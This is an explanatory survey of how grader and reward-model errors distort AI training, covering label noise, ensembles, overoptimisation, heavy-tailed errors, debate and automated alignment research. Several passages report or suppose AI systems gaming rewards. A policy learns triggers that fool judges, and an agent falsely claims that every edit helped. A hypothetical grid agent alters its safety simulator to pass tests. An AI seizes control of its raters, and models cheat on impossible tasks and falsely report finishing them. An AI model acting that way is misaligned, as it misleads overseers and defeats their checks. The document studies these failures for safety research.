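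The earlier example of a wrong key shows why. The right answer is 12, but the key lists 15, and half of the policy's wrong answers are 15. On this question, the checker rejects every right answer and rewards half of the wrong ones, so J is 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. On a question with a correct key, J is 1. A correction based on the overall error rates treats both questions alike, so it still pushes the policy towards 15.

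Even a backward correction with this question's own rates would work badly, because it would give −1 to the answer 15 and +1 to every other answer, right or wrong. A developer who knew those rates would do better to fix the answer key.

Gupta and Joshi found that rechecking labels was the only remedy that had worked for wrong answer keys. For the database questions, one researcher proposed each correction and another checked it, repeating this until both were satisfied. Developers can often narrow down where to look for errors. In one study of programming tasks, 16 sample programs per task were enough to predict which unit tests would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false positives.

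If a checker mostly errs by rejecting right answers, another grader can review just the answers it rejects. In one study, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second grader improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. But the second grader may also accept wrong answers that the checker had correctly rejected, and the study didn't report how often this happened.

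### Estimate a flip rate for each pair

Preference labels have a similar problem, because raters make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let every pair have its own flip rate, ε. If p is the chance that an error-free label would favour the recorded response, then:

chance of the recorded label = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

Training fits this probability to the labels instead of p. If ε is zero, nothing changes. If ε is 50%, the label carries no information, so the pair has no effect. Above 50%, the pair pushes the model towards the response the rater rejected.

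Since ε is unobserved, a small logistic regression estimates it for each pair from the lengths of the responses, the probabilities the language model assigns them, and the difference between the scores it gives them. Training alternates between updating this regression and updating the language model.

The researchers flipped up to 40% of labels in two public datasets. At 40%, Llama-3.1-8B ranked 65% of test pairs correctly when trained with ordinary DPO, 67% with the best competing method and 79% with the new method. The gain is large, but the test favored the new method because the artificial flips were closely tied to response length, which the method used to estimate flip rates. Without added flips, the new method raised a smaller model's ranking accuracy on one of the datasets from 68% to 73%, but the model's responses won no more often than with ordinary DPO.

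The mathematical guarantee for recovering the true preferences also requires accurate flip rates, and the one for recovering the flip rates requires accurate preferences. In practice, the method first trains the language model briefly, in the hope that it learns real preferences before it learns the errors.

It also can't represent the length bias from the first section, where raters wrongly chose the longer response in 2,000 pairs. There, 29% of labels favouring the longer response were wrong, and none of those favouring the shorter one were. The method's features stay the same when the two responses are swapped, so it would have to give both kinds of label the same flip rate. Adding a feature for which response is longer wouldn't be enough, because the labels alone can't show whether raters are biased towards length or longer responses really are better. A developer needs some trusted labels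 to tell which is true.

### Average several graders, or trust the most sceptical

When graders make different mistakes, a developer can compare their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. With invented scores and a penalty of half the variance:

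| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Bad, and one model overrates it | 2, 2, 2, 2, 8 | 3.2 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Bad, and all five overrate it | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 5.0 |

The mean ranks the second response above the good one because of a single faulty model. The two conservative methods avoid that mistake, but all three methods rank the good response below the one that every model overrates.

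The experiments used a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward, and some flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between raters. Each method picked the best of up to 12,500 responses. Ensembles improved the true score of the chosen responses over a single reward model by up to about 30% without flipped labels and 75% with them. With flipped labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the true score falls, but the conservative methods avoided it. In reinforcement learning, the conservative methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

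These flips were random, and models with different seeds can fit them differently. But if raters prefer long answers, all five models will learn that preference from the same labels. They also start from the same pretrained model, so they can inherit its biases. As Coste and colleagues point out, taking the lowest score helps only if at least one model doesn't overrate the response. Tan and colleagues' ensemble has the same limit, since both copies start from one model.

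Requiring every AI judge on a panel to accept an answer is the pass-or-fail version of taking the lowest score. Zhou's experiment showed that a policy can learn to fool such a panel even when the judges come from different companies.

### Exploitable errors

Rescaling cannot fix an error that the policy can learn to trigger. If the policy learns to include a phrase that the grader always accepts in every wrong answer, a correction based on the old error rates turns each false reward of 1 into 1.5. Gupta and Joshi found no tests of backward or forward correction against such errors.

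Developers can instead retrain a judge to resist known triggers. In one study, this reduced the average number of false positives during reinforcement learning from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. But a new search found other triggers that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

Occasional checks from outside the loop are more promising because they don't require anyone to guess the trigger. But they have to be frequent enough, since a correct grader at every tenth step didn't prevent the worst collapse in the arithmetic experiments.

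### Prove the majority answer

When a policy votes on its own answers, the main danger is that the most common answer is wrong. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) checks only that answer. A program translates the question and the majority answer into a formal statement and tries to prove it in Lean, a system that checks every step of a proof. If the proof succeeds, responses with that answer earn 1 and the others earn 0. This takes one check per group of responses, however many different answers the group contains.

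If there is no proof, the method penalises the majority answer, because rewarding it would bring the old problem back. It rewards the other answers, giving more to the more popular ones, because the policy would learn nothing if no answer were rewarded. Suppose four of eight responses give the majority answer, two agree on another answer, and the last two each give a different one. With the penalty strength set to 1, each majority response gets −0.25, each of the pair gets +0.33, and each of the last two gets +0.17.

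This fallback is risky because nobody has checked the answers it rewards. The policy also loses reward when the majority answer is right but hard to prove. Even so, three models trained with this method did almost as well as when they were trained with correct answers. One averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56.

Lean verifies the proof, but it can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question. Gupta and Joshi report that 84.5% of the answers this pipeline accepted were right, so about one in six was a false positive. The method also works only on questions that a program can translate into formal mathematics, which excludes most of what people ask a chatbot.

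A much less accurate check can still help if its result isn't treated as final. In another study in the survey, only 25% to 39% of the answers that a verification tool accepted were right. Giving the accepted answers extra weight in the vote beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding every rejected answer made results worse.

### Buy labels for a fifth of the problems

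Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, used correct answers for 20% of maths problems and majority votes for some or all of the rest. The table gives average scores on six maths benchmarks.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Correct answers for a random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Correct answers for a chosen 20% | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
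| Correct answers for all | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labeling a random set of examples did no better than labeling none, and training still collapsed. Labeling the chosen 20% kept training stable and gave most of the benefit of labeling everything.

To choose what to label, the researchers measure how much supplying the correct answer would change a group's advantages. Suppose 8 of 16 responses agree on a wrong answer. The change is 4.0 if none of the other eight is right, 6.3 if one is and 7.8 if seven are. A label is therefore most useful when the policy produces the right answer often but one wrong answer slightly more often.

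Calculating this value requires the correct answer, so two small classifiers predict the value from signals such as the spread of answers and the length of the responses. The first predicts whether the majority is right, and the second predicts how much a correct answer would change the advantages if the majority is wrong. The classifiers learn from the correct answers bought so far.

The table overstates the benefit of choosing well, because the successful method also discards problems. In the setting that worked best for the 4-billion-parameter model, that method kept majority votes for the 25% of problems where they seemed most reliable, bought answers for 20% and dropped the rest. The random method bought answers for 20% and trained on majority votes for the other 80%. Dropping those votes improved the random method. Choosing well does help, since scores fell when random choice among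 the doubtful problems replaced the second classifier. But a developer with a small budget should first stop training on labels that are probably wrong.

### Check an agent against the world

An answer key won't help if the aim is to change something in the world, such as the number of people who sign up on a website. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an AI agent repeatedly edit a signup page. A simulator that the agent couldn't access calculated the number of signups from properties such as the page's size and number of steps. A grader decided which edits to keep, and the agent continued from there without any training. The page started with 33 signups.

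| Grader | Accepted changes that didn't help | Rejected real improvements | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 100% | 0% | 77 |
| A stronger model that read the files and changes | 40% | 38% | 87 |
| The simulator's record | 0% | 0% | 113 |

The agent said every change was an improvement, but 56% weren't. The stronger model was more critical, but 44% of the changes it accepted still reduced signups. For instance, it approved adding star ratings and user counts, which sounded sensible but lowered signups. On a second task, where the files showed whether the agent had met the requirements, the same model accepted no useless changes. Its problem on the first task was therefore missing information, and a more capable judge with the same information might have done no better.

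The last row's error rates are zero by definition, because the simulator's record also defined what counted as an improvement. Each grader had only three runs of six changes, so the final numbers are rough. Real records are noisier than the simulator's. The simulator used the same imaginary visitors every time, so it could detect a loss of one signup. On a real website with about 100 signups per round, chance alone would often change that count by 10.

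An outside record can also measure the wrong thing. When the agent removed the email verification step, signups rose, so the change was recorded as an improvement. The stronger model rejected the change because it would let in unverified accounts, and the website's owner would probably have wanted it rejected too.

### Remedies compared

| Remedy | Error tested | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
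| Backward or forward correction | Random flips, rejected formats, real reward models | Labels or a second grader to estimate error rates | Forward correction failed on wrong keys that matched the model's mistakes |
| Recheck keys and unit tests | Wrong keys, tests that accept wrong code | Expert time for each item | Misses whatever nobody rechecks |
| A flip rate for each preference pair | Artificial flips tied to length | Little extra computing | Can't tell a shared bias from a real preference |
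| Ensemble with conservative scoring | Random flips in preference labels | Several reward models | Errors that all the models share |
| Retrain the judge on known triggers | Triggers found by search | A search and retraining | New triggers still work |
| A correct grader at some steps | Planted triggers | A correct grader for 10% to 50% of steps | The policy keeps producing the trigger |
| Proof of the majority answer | Wrong majority votes in maths | One translation and proof attempt per question | Unfaithful translations, right answers without a proof |
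| Correct answers for a chosen 20% | Wrong majority votes in maths and logic | The answers and two small classifiers | Random choice didn't prevent collapse |
| Outside records | An agent's mistaken claims of progress | Access to real results, and time to collect them | Narrow or noisy measures |

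## Judge how much harm an undetected bias can do

Some biases will survive every remedy in the previous section, so a developer also has to judge how much harm a missed one could do. Most of the examples so far did modest damage, such as too many lists, too much flattery or too many mentions of goblins. People disagree about whether the damage would stay modest in AI systems far more capable than their raters.

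Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks an undetected bias in human ratings would be fatal. In point 20 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The theory that best predicts people's ratings will include those errors, so a better learner will copy them more faithfully. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that then perfectly maximised its ratings would kill the people who gave them.

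The first half of this argument is sound. In the length example, more labels only made the reward model's preference for length more exact. The second half requires much more, namely that the AI pursues high ratings as a goal and that the highest ratings go to something terrible. In point 18, Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect the second condition to hold, since an AI can also get high ratings by deceiving or replacing its raters.

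### Slightly off everywhere, or far off somewhere

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), Eli Tyre asks the AI safety researcher John Wentworth why a reward model that is "a little off, in a predictable direction" would be catastrophic. Wentworth replies that it wouldn't be if it were only a little off everywhere, but he expects ratings in some situations to be "spectacularly far off" from what people want. He thinks the word "bias" is misleading because it suggests that the ratings are roughly right.

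A reward model's average error says little about this danger. Suppose its scores are within 0.1 points of the truth for all but one in 10,000 of the policy's responses. The exception is a harmful response that it overrates by 10 points, which puts it above all the others. The average error is still only about 0.1. But best-of-n selection will pick a harmful response whenever there is one among the candidates:

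| Candidates (n) | Chance of picking a harmful response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.99% |

A biased reward model that is safe for light use can still be dangerous for heavy use. An ordinary test on a few hundred responses would probably miss the bias.

Wentworth also explains why an AI might come to pursue ratings. A capable model will probably have one internal concept of human happiness and another of how raters give scores. Wherever the two differ during training, the model earns more reward by acting on its concept of how raters give scores. Once deployed, such an AI might force its raters to press the thumbs-up button, or fill the ratings database with positive scores.

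Tyre objects that raters would punish anything like this during training. Wentworth answers that an AI in a simulated test would expect the real raters to mark it down for misbehaving, so it would behave well. Outside the test, it could raise its ratings by taking control of the raters.

Tyre still suspects that a model might learn simpler rules early in training, such as never hurting people, and keep them. These rules would make the AI safe only if they generalised by the right amount. A rule against stabbing people with one type of knife is too narrow, and "do whatever the raters would approve of" is too broad. Wentworth expects more general AI systems to rely less on such rules and more on planning towards a goal. Tyre replies that GPT-4 was already fairly general and looked to him more like a collection of rules of thumb. The harm a bias does may depend more on whether the AI relies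 on such rules or on planning than on the size of the bias.

### The comparison with random noise

The writer Zack Davis has made the case for a more hopeful view. One of his arguments is that neural networks learned well in experiments by Rolnick and colleagues even when wrong labels far outnumbered right ones. If so, biased ratings might reduce performance only a little.

That comparison is much weaker for systematic errors. In the length example, biased labels taught the reward model to give points for length even though most labels were right for every kind of pair. The image networks were also tested on ordinary images, whereas a policy writes its own responses, and training pushes it towards those the reward model overrates.

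Davis's other arguments don't depend on label noise. He points out that language models get most of their abilities from human text before anyone rates their responses. In a 2017 experiment, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to place itself between the camera and a ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. That robot learned everything from its reward, whereas a language model starts with a great deal of information about how people behave and what they mean by a request, and RLHF only adjusts the model.

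The penalty for moving away from the starting policy also limits how much RLHF can change. Developers usually measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the new policy's responses:

KL = average of ln(new probability / old probability)

If a certain kind of response made up a share p of the old policy's output, a new policy that writes nothing else has a KL divergence from the old one of at least ln(1/p) nats. That minimum is 1.6 nats for a habit that appeared in 20% of responses and 20.7 nats for a bizarre response that appeared once in a billion. A KL penalty therefore strongly discourages the new policy from relying on responses the old one would almost never have written, such as an elaborate threat against its rater, but it does much less to stop flattery, invented citations and other common faults.

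Davis adds that people can study the failures of today's models and fix them before models become dangerous. Wentworth replies that this works only for failures people notice. If raters share a false belief, the model learns to repeat it, and if they never check citations, the model can learn to invent them. Its ratings stay high in both cases. Finding such errors requires a better grader than the one used in training.

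### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy moves further towards high scores. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and used the large one to measure the true score.

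The true score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: true score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α sets how quickly the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. In best-of-n, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the true score peaks at a d of 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 responses, and falls with further optimisation. The researchers found the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

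Random error alone would not produce this fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. A response that scores 4 points above the mean will then be, on average, 2 points better than the mean, so choosing higher scores still brings better responses. Gao and colleagues therefore suspect that reward models fail on responses unlike those they were trained on. For example, longer answers may be better in the training data but stop improving beyond a certain length, while the reward model keeps scoring them higher.

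Some of their findings are reassuring. Larger reward models and more data reduced overoptimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at about the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between the reward model's score and the true score was nearly the same. But the researchers compared only two policy sizes, and they warn that more capable models might actively manipulate a reward model, which theirs were too weak to do.

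The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any distance from the starting policy, the true score was no better with a penalty than without one.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. GPT-4's judgments stood in for the true reward. Correcting for response length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so correcting a known bias may not solve the problem.

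Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how far a given amount of preference data can take a policy. In their model, the gain in true reward has an upper limit:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of all responses that would suit a given prompt. If p is one half, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the upper limit set by the data from 3.7σ to 5.3σ. A developer should therefore let the policy move further only as the logarithm of the number of comparisons grows. The same limit applies to labels with random errors. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

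Both Gao's and Aouad's experiments leave out the harm that Yudkowsky and Wentworth worry about. The large model that supplied the labels also supplied the final score, so any bias it had would count as correct. The experiments measured how badly a reward model can fail to match its labels. When the labels also differ from what people want, that adds to the harm the experiments measured, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

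### Errors with heavy tails

How quickly errors become rarer as they get larger also matters. A distribution has a light tail if extreme values become rarer at least exponentially fast, as with people's heights. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, extreme values are much more common.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true value plus error. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no maximum, weakening the KL penalty makes the true value grow without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies get an enormous reward even though they barely differ from the starting policy and are no more useful.

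Suppose a useless response gets a bonus of t points by mistake. A policy has to write that response 1/t of the time to raise its average reward by 1 point. The resulting KL divergence from the starting policy depends on how likely the starting policy was to write the response, which in the table is 1/t³ for the heavy tail and e^−t for the light one.

| Bonus in points (t) | Share of responses needed | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
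|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

When errors have a heavy tail, the policy can exploit larger ones with less KL divergence. If an error adds a bonus of 1,000 points, the policy can leave 99.9% of its responses unchanged and still gain the extra point on average, with almost no penalty. When the tail is light, the KL divergence needed to gain that point approaches 1 nat, so the penalty can still discourage the policy from exploiting the errors.

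Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that one of the models would score extremely high. Using the highest-scoring text they found in 1% of responses would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points. A better search might have found text that inflates the reward more.

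Developers can also rule out heavy tails by limiting the reward, at least when the true value isn't heavy-tailed. When it is, as in trading, an agent with limited rewards would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss. A limit also doesn't make a grader safe. The checker that accepted any response containing "python" gave only rewards of 0 and 1, and training against it still ended in collapse.

Light tails are enough only if the errors are independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors cause harm even though they average zero at every level of quality. Quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward is exact for responses more than 1 point better or worse than average, but has random errors with a standard deviation of 2 for those in between. The very highest rewards then go almost entirely to middling responses with large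 positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say the average quality of the selected responses approaches 0 as the reward increases, although their set-up implies that it approaches 1. Either way, selecting for ever higher rewards eventually stops improving quality, whereas with an exact reward quality would keep rising.

They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall. If so, it is not enough for a developer to check whether a grader's errors average out to zero.

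### When the highest reward is a catastrophe

An undetected bias may only make an answer worse, or it may lead to a disaster. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents that act in the world and earn rewards for outcomes. It describes a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. The agent's reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective systems shut equipment down, so the agent loosens the thresholds for a shutdown. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes, which leaves the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

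An incompetent agent could hardly do this, since its changes to the code would never be accepted. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent needs an enormous amount of information about what people want before its objective is safe:

bits needed ≥ (1 / attainability) × gap

Attainability is the highest average chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome. It is tiny in a complicated world, where nobody knows in advance which outcomes will be possible. The gap, also measured in bits, is how far acceptable performance is above what the agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal.

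Whether the total is impractical depends on the values assumed. If acceptable performance is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an arbitrary goal would achieve 0.01, and attainability is one in a million, the formula gives 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two responses provides at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is expensive but possible. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive total by assuming that describing one safe outcome takes terabytes and that the agent needs millions or billions of alternatives.

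The theorem also limits how far the agent can generalise. In the basic version, an agent that learns one outcome is bad learns nothing about any other. An extended version groups similar outcomes together, but the agent still learns nothing about one group from another. Real preferences have much more structure, and models learn a lot of it from pretraining on human text. The theorem also assumes that the agent perfectly maximises a fixed objective, the assumption Tyre and Wentworth disagreed about. It makes Yudkowsky's conclusion more precise but doesn't show that real systems meet the theorem's conditions.

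The same paper proves that, even with very little information about what people want, there is an imperfect objective that does better than no optimisation, provided that the agent stays close enough to its starting behaviour. Stopping early is therefore one of the few precautions a developer can take against a suspected bias without knowing what it is.

### Strong models with weak supervisors

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a strong model copies the mistakes of a weaker supervisor. They trained a small model on a task, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. The researchers had the correct answers, so they could see when the larger model did better than its teacher. They summarised the result as the performance gap recovered:

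gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 66%, and a student trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered 30% of the gap.

The students generally beat their teachers, which is encouraging for people who must supervise more capable systems, but they also copied many of their teachers' mistakes. Wentworth roughly estimated the rates for language tasks from the paper's charts. The teacher was right about 60% of the time. The student agreed with about 90% of the teacher's right answers and, at a medium size, about 70% of its wrong ones. The student was therefore wrong on about 34% of questions: 6% where the teacher was right and 28% where both were wrong.

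Copying doesn't explain all of the 28%, because a student trained on correct answers would also have missed some of those questions. Larger students agreed less often with the teacher's mistakes, which suggests that more capable models don't always copy errors more closely. But students copied the teacher's errors much more when the researchers made those errors easy to predict.

That last result supports Yudkowsky's emphasis on regular errors. A small model's mistakes on hard questions may be too irregular for a student to learn, but a rater's preference for longer answers is very easy to learn. The average result for weak teachers is therefore probably too optimistic when applied to human bias.

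### Debate with a judge who is sometimes wrong

Debate is one proposal for supervising work that people can't check directly. Two AI systems argue about a claim and break the dispute into smaller questions until a person can settle one of them. If the person's errors are systematic, asking the same question again won't correct them, so the debate has to reach its conclusion through different questions.

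In 2025, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) proposed a way to make debate tolerate such errors. They assume that people answer at most a fraction ε (epsilon) of questions wrongly and don't know which ones. In the debate, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace the human answers to them with any answers he likes.

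If Alice's case depends on a single human judgment, Bob can reverse it. She can win only if her case survives every set of changes Bob is allowed to make. If people's real mistakes make up no more than ε, her case survives those too. This is a strong guarantee, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The requirement may also be too strict. A commenter on the proposal pointed out that the questions relevant to one claim could be a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob might be able to overturn every answer Alice needs.

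The questions ε refers to also matter. Suppose ε is 1%, and people are always wrong about certain strange questions that make up 0.5% of those they normally face. The assumption holds for the normal mix of questions. But if trained debaters learn to steer a third of their disputes towards the strange ones, people will give the wrong answer in a third of the cases that decide a debate. Hilton and Irving call the questions people normally face the natural distribution, and those the trained debaters lead them to the induced distribution. A developer can observe the induced distribution by running the debaters, but low human error on ordinary questions is little evidence of low error there.

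Bob's set of questions is also far too large to write down. Hilton and Irving suggest saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate and asking it whether to reject each human answer. The developer can test Cliff on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. However, Cliff would have to work out much of Bob's strategy in advance.

Estimating ε is just as difficult, because the method is meant for questions without an answer key. One reply to the proposal suggests comparing ordinary answers with those of larger, more expert teams with more time, although experts can share a bias too. Another option is to raise ε until debate stops producing useful work, then lower it a little. This finds the largest error rate at which the method is still useful, but not how often people are wrong.

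### Safety research that reviewers cannot check

AI companies may soon rely on AI systems to do much of the research on whether the next AI system is safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this research will contain systematic errors that reviewers miss, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. The paper focuses on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and where human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a test on a small model implies about a much more capable one.

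Training on human approval tends to favour mistakes that reviewers don't catch. Suppose 100 papers have a serious flaw, obvious in 80 and subtle in 20. If reviewers catch 90% of the obvious flaws and 20% of the subtle ones, 8 papers with obvious flaws and 16 with subtle ones will pass. The share with subtle flaws rises from a fifth of the original 100 to two-thirds of the flawed papers that get rewarded, and the next model learns from those rewards.

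AI systems may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that tests whether a model is secretly scheming and puts the word "scheming" in the test file's name, where the model can read it.

Papers that are individually sound can together support a misleading conclusion. Suppose ten papers each find the next model safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all are wrong when it is false, that chance is at least 5%. AI researchers built from the same model are especially likely to share assumptions, for the same reason that related AI judges share mistakes.

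In evaluations published in spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of samples, according to Bowkis and colleagues. These results are evidence that models sometimes present failed work as success, but not that reviewers would be fooled. Bowkis and colleagues agree that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

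In most sciences, later work can correct a mistake that reviewers missed. Here, the correction may come too late if the mistake leads a company to deploy a dangerous system. Debate could help with individual questions, but existing versions have no good way to combine many uncertain judgments that may all be wrong for the same reason. Training on easier tasks and hoping the skill carries over has a similar weakness, because nobody can measure performance on the harder task.

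Bowkis and colleagues haven't measured how often reviewers miss errors in AI-written research, or whether they miss more there than in human-written research. They suggest having one team use an AI system to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them. They also suggest giving non-experts different kinds of AI assistance and asking them to judge work that experts can check. Planted errors may be easier to find than errors that remain after an AI system is trained for human approval, so the first test could underestimate how many errors reviewers would miss.
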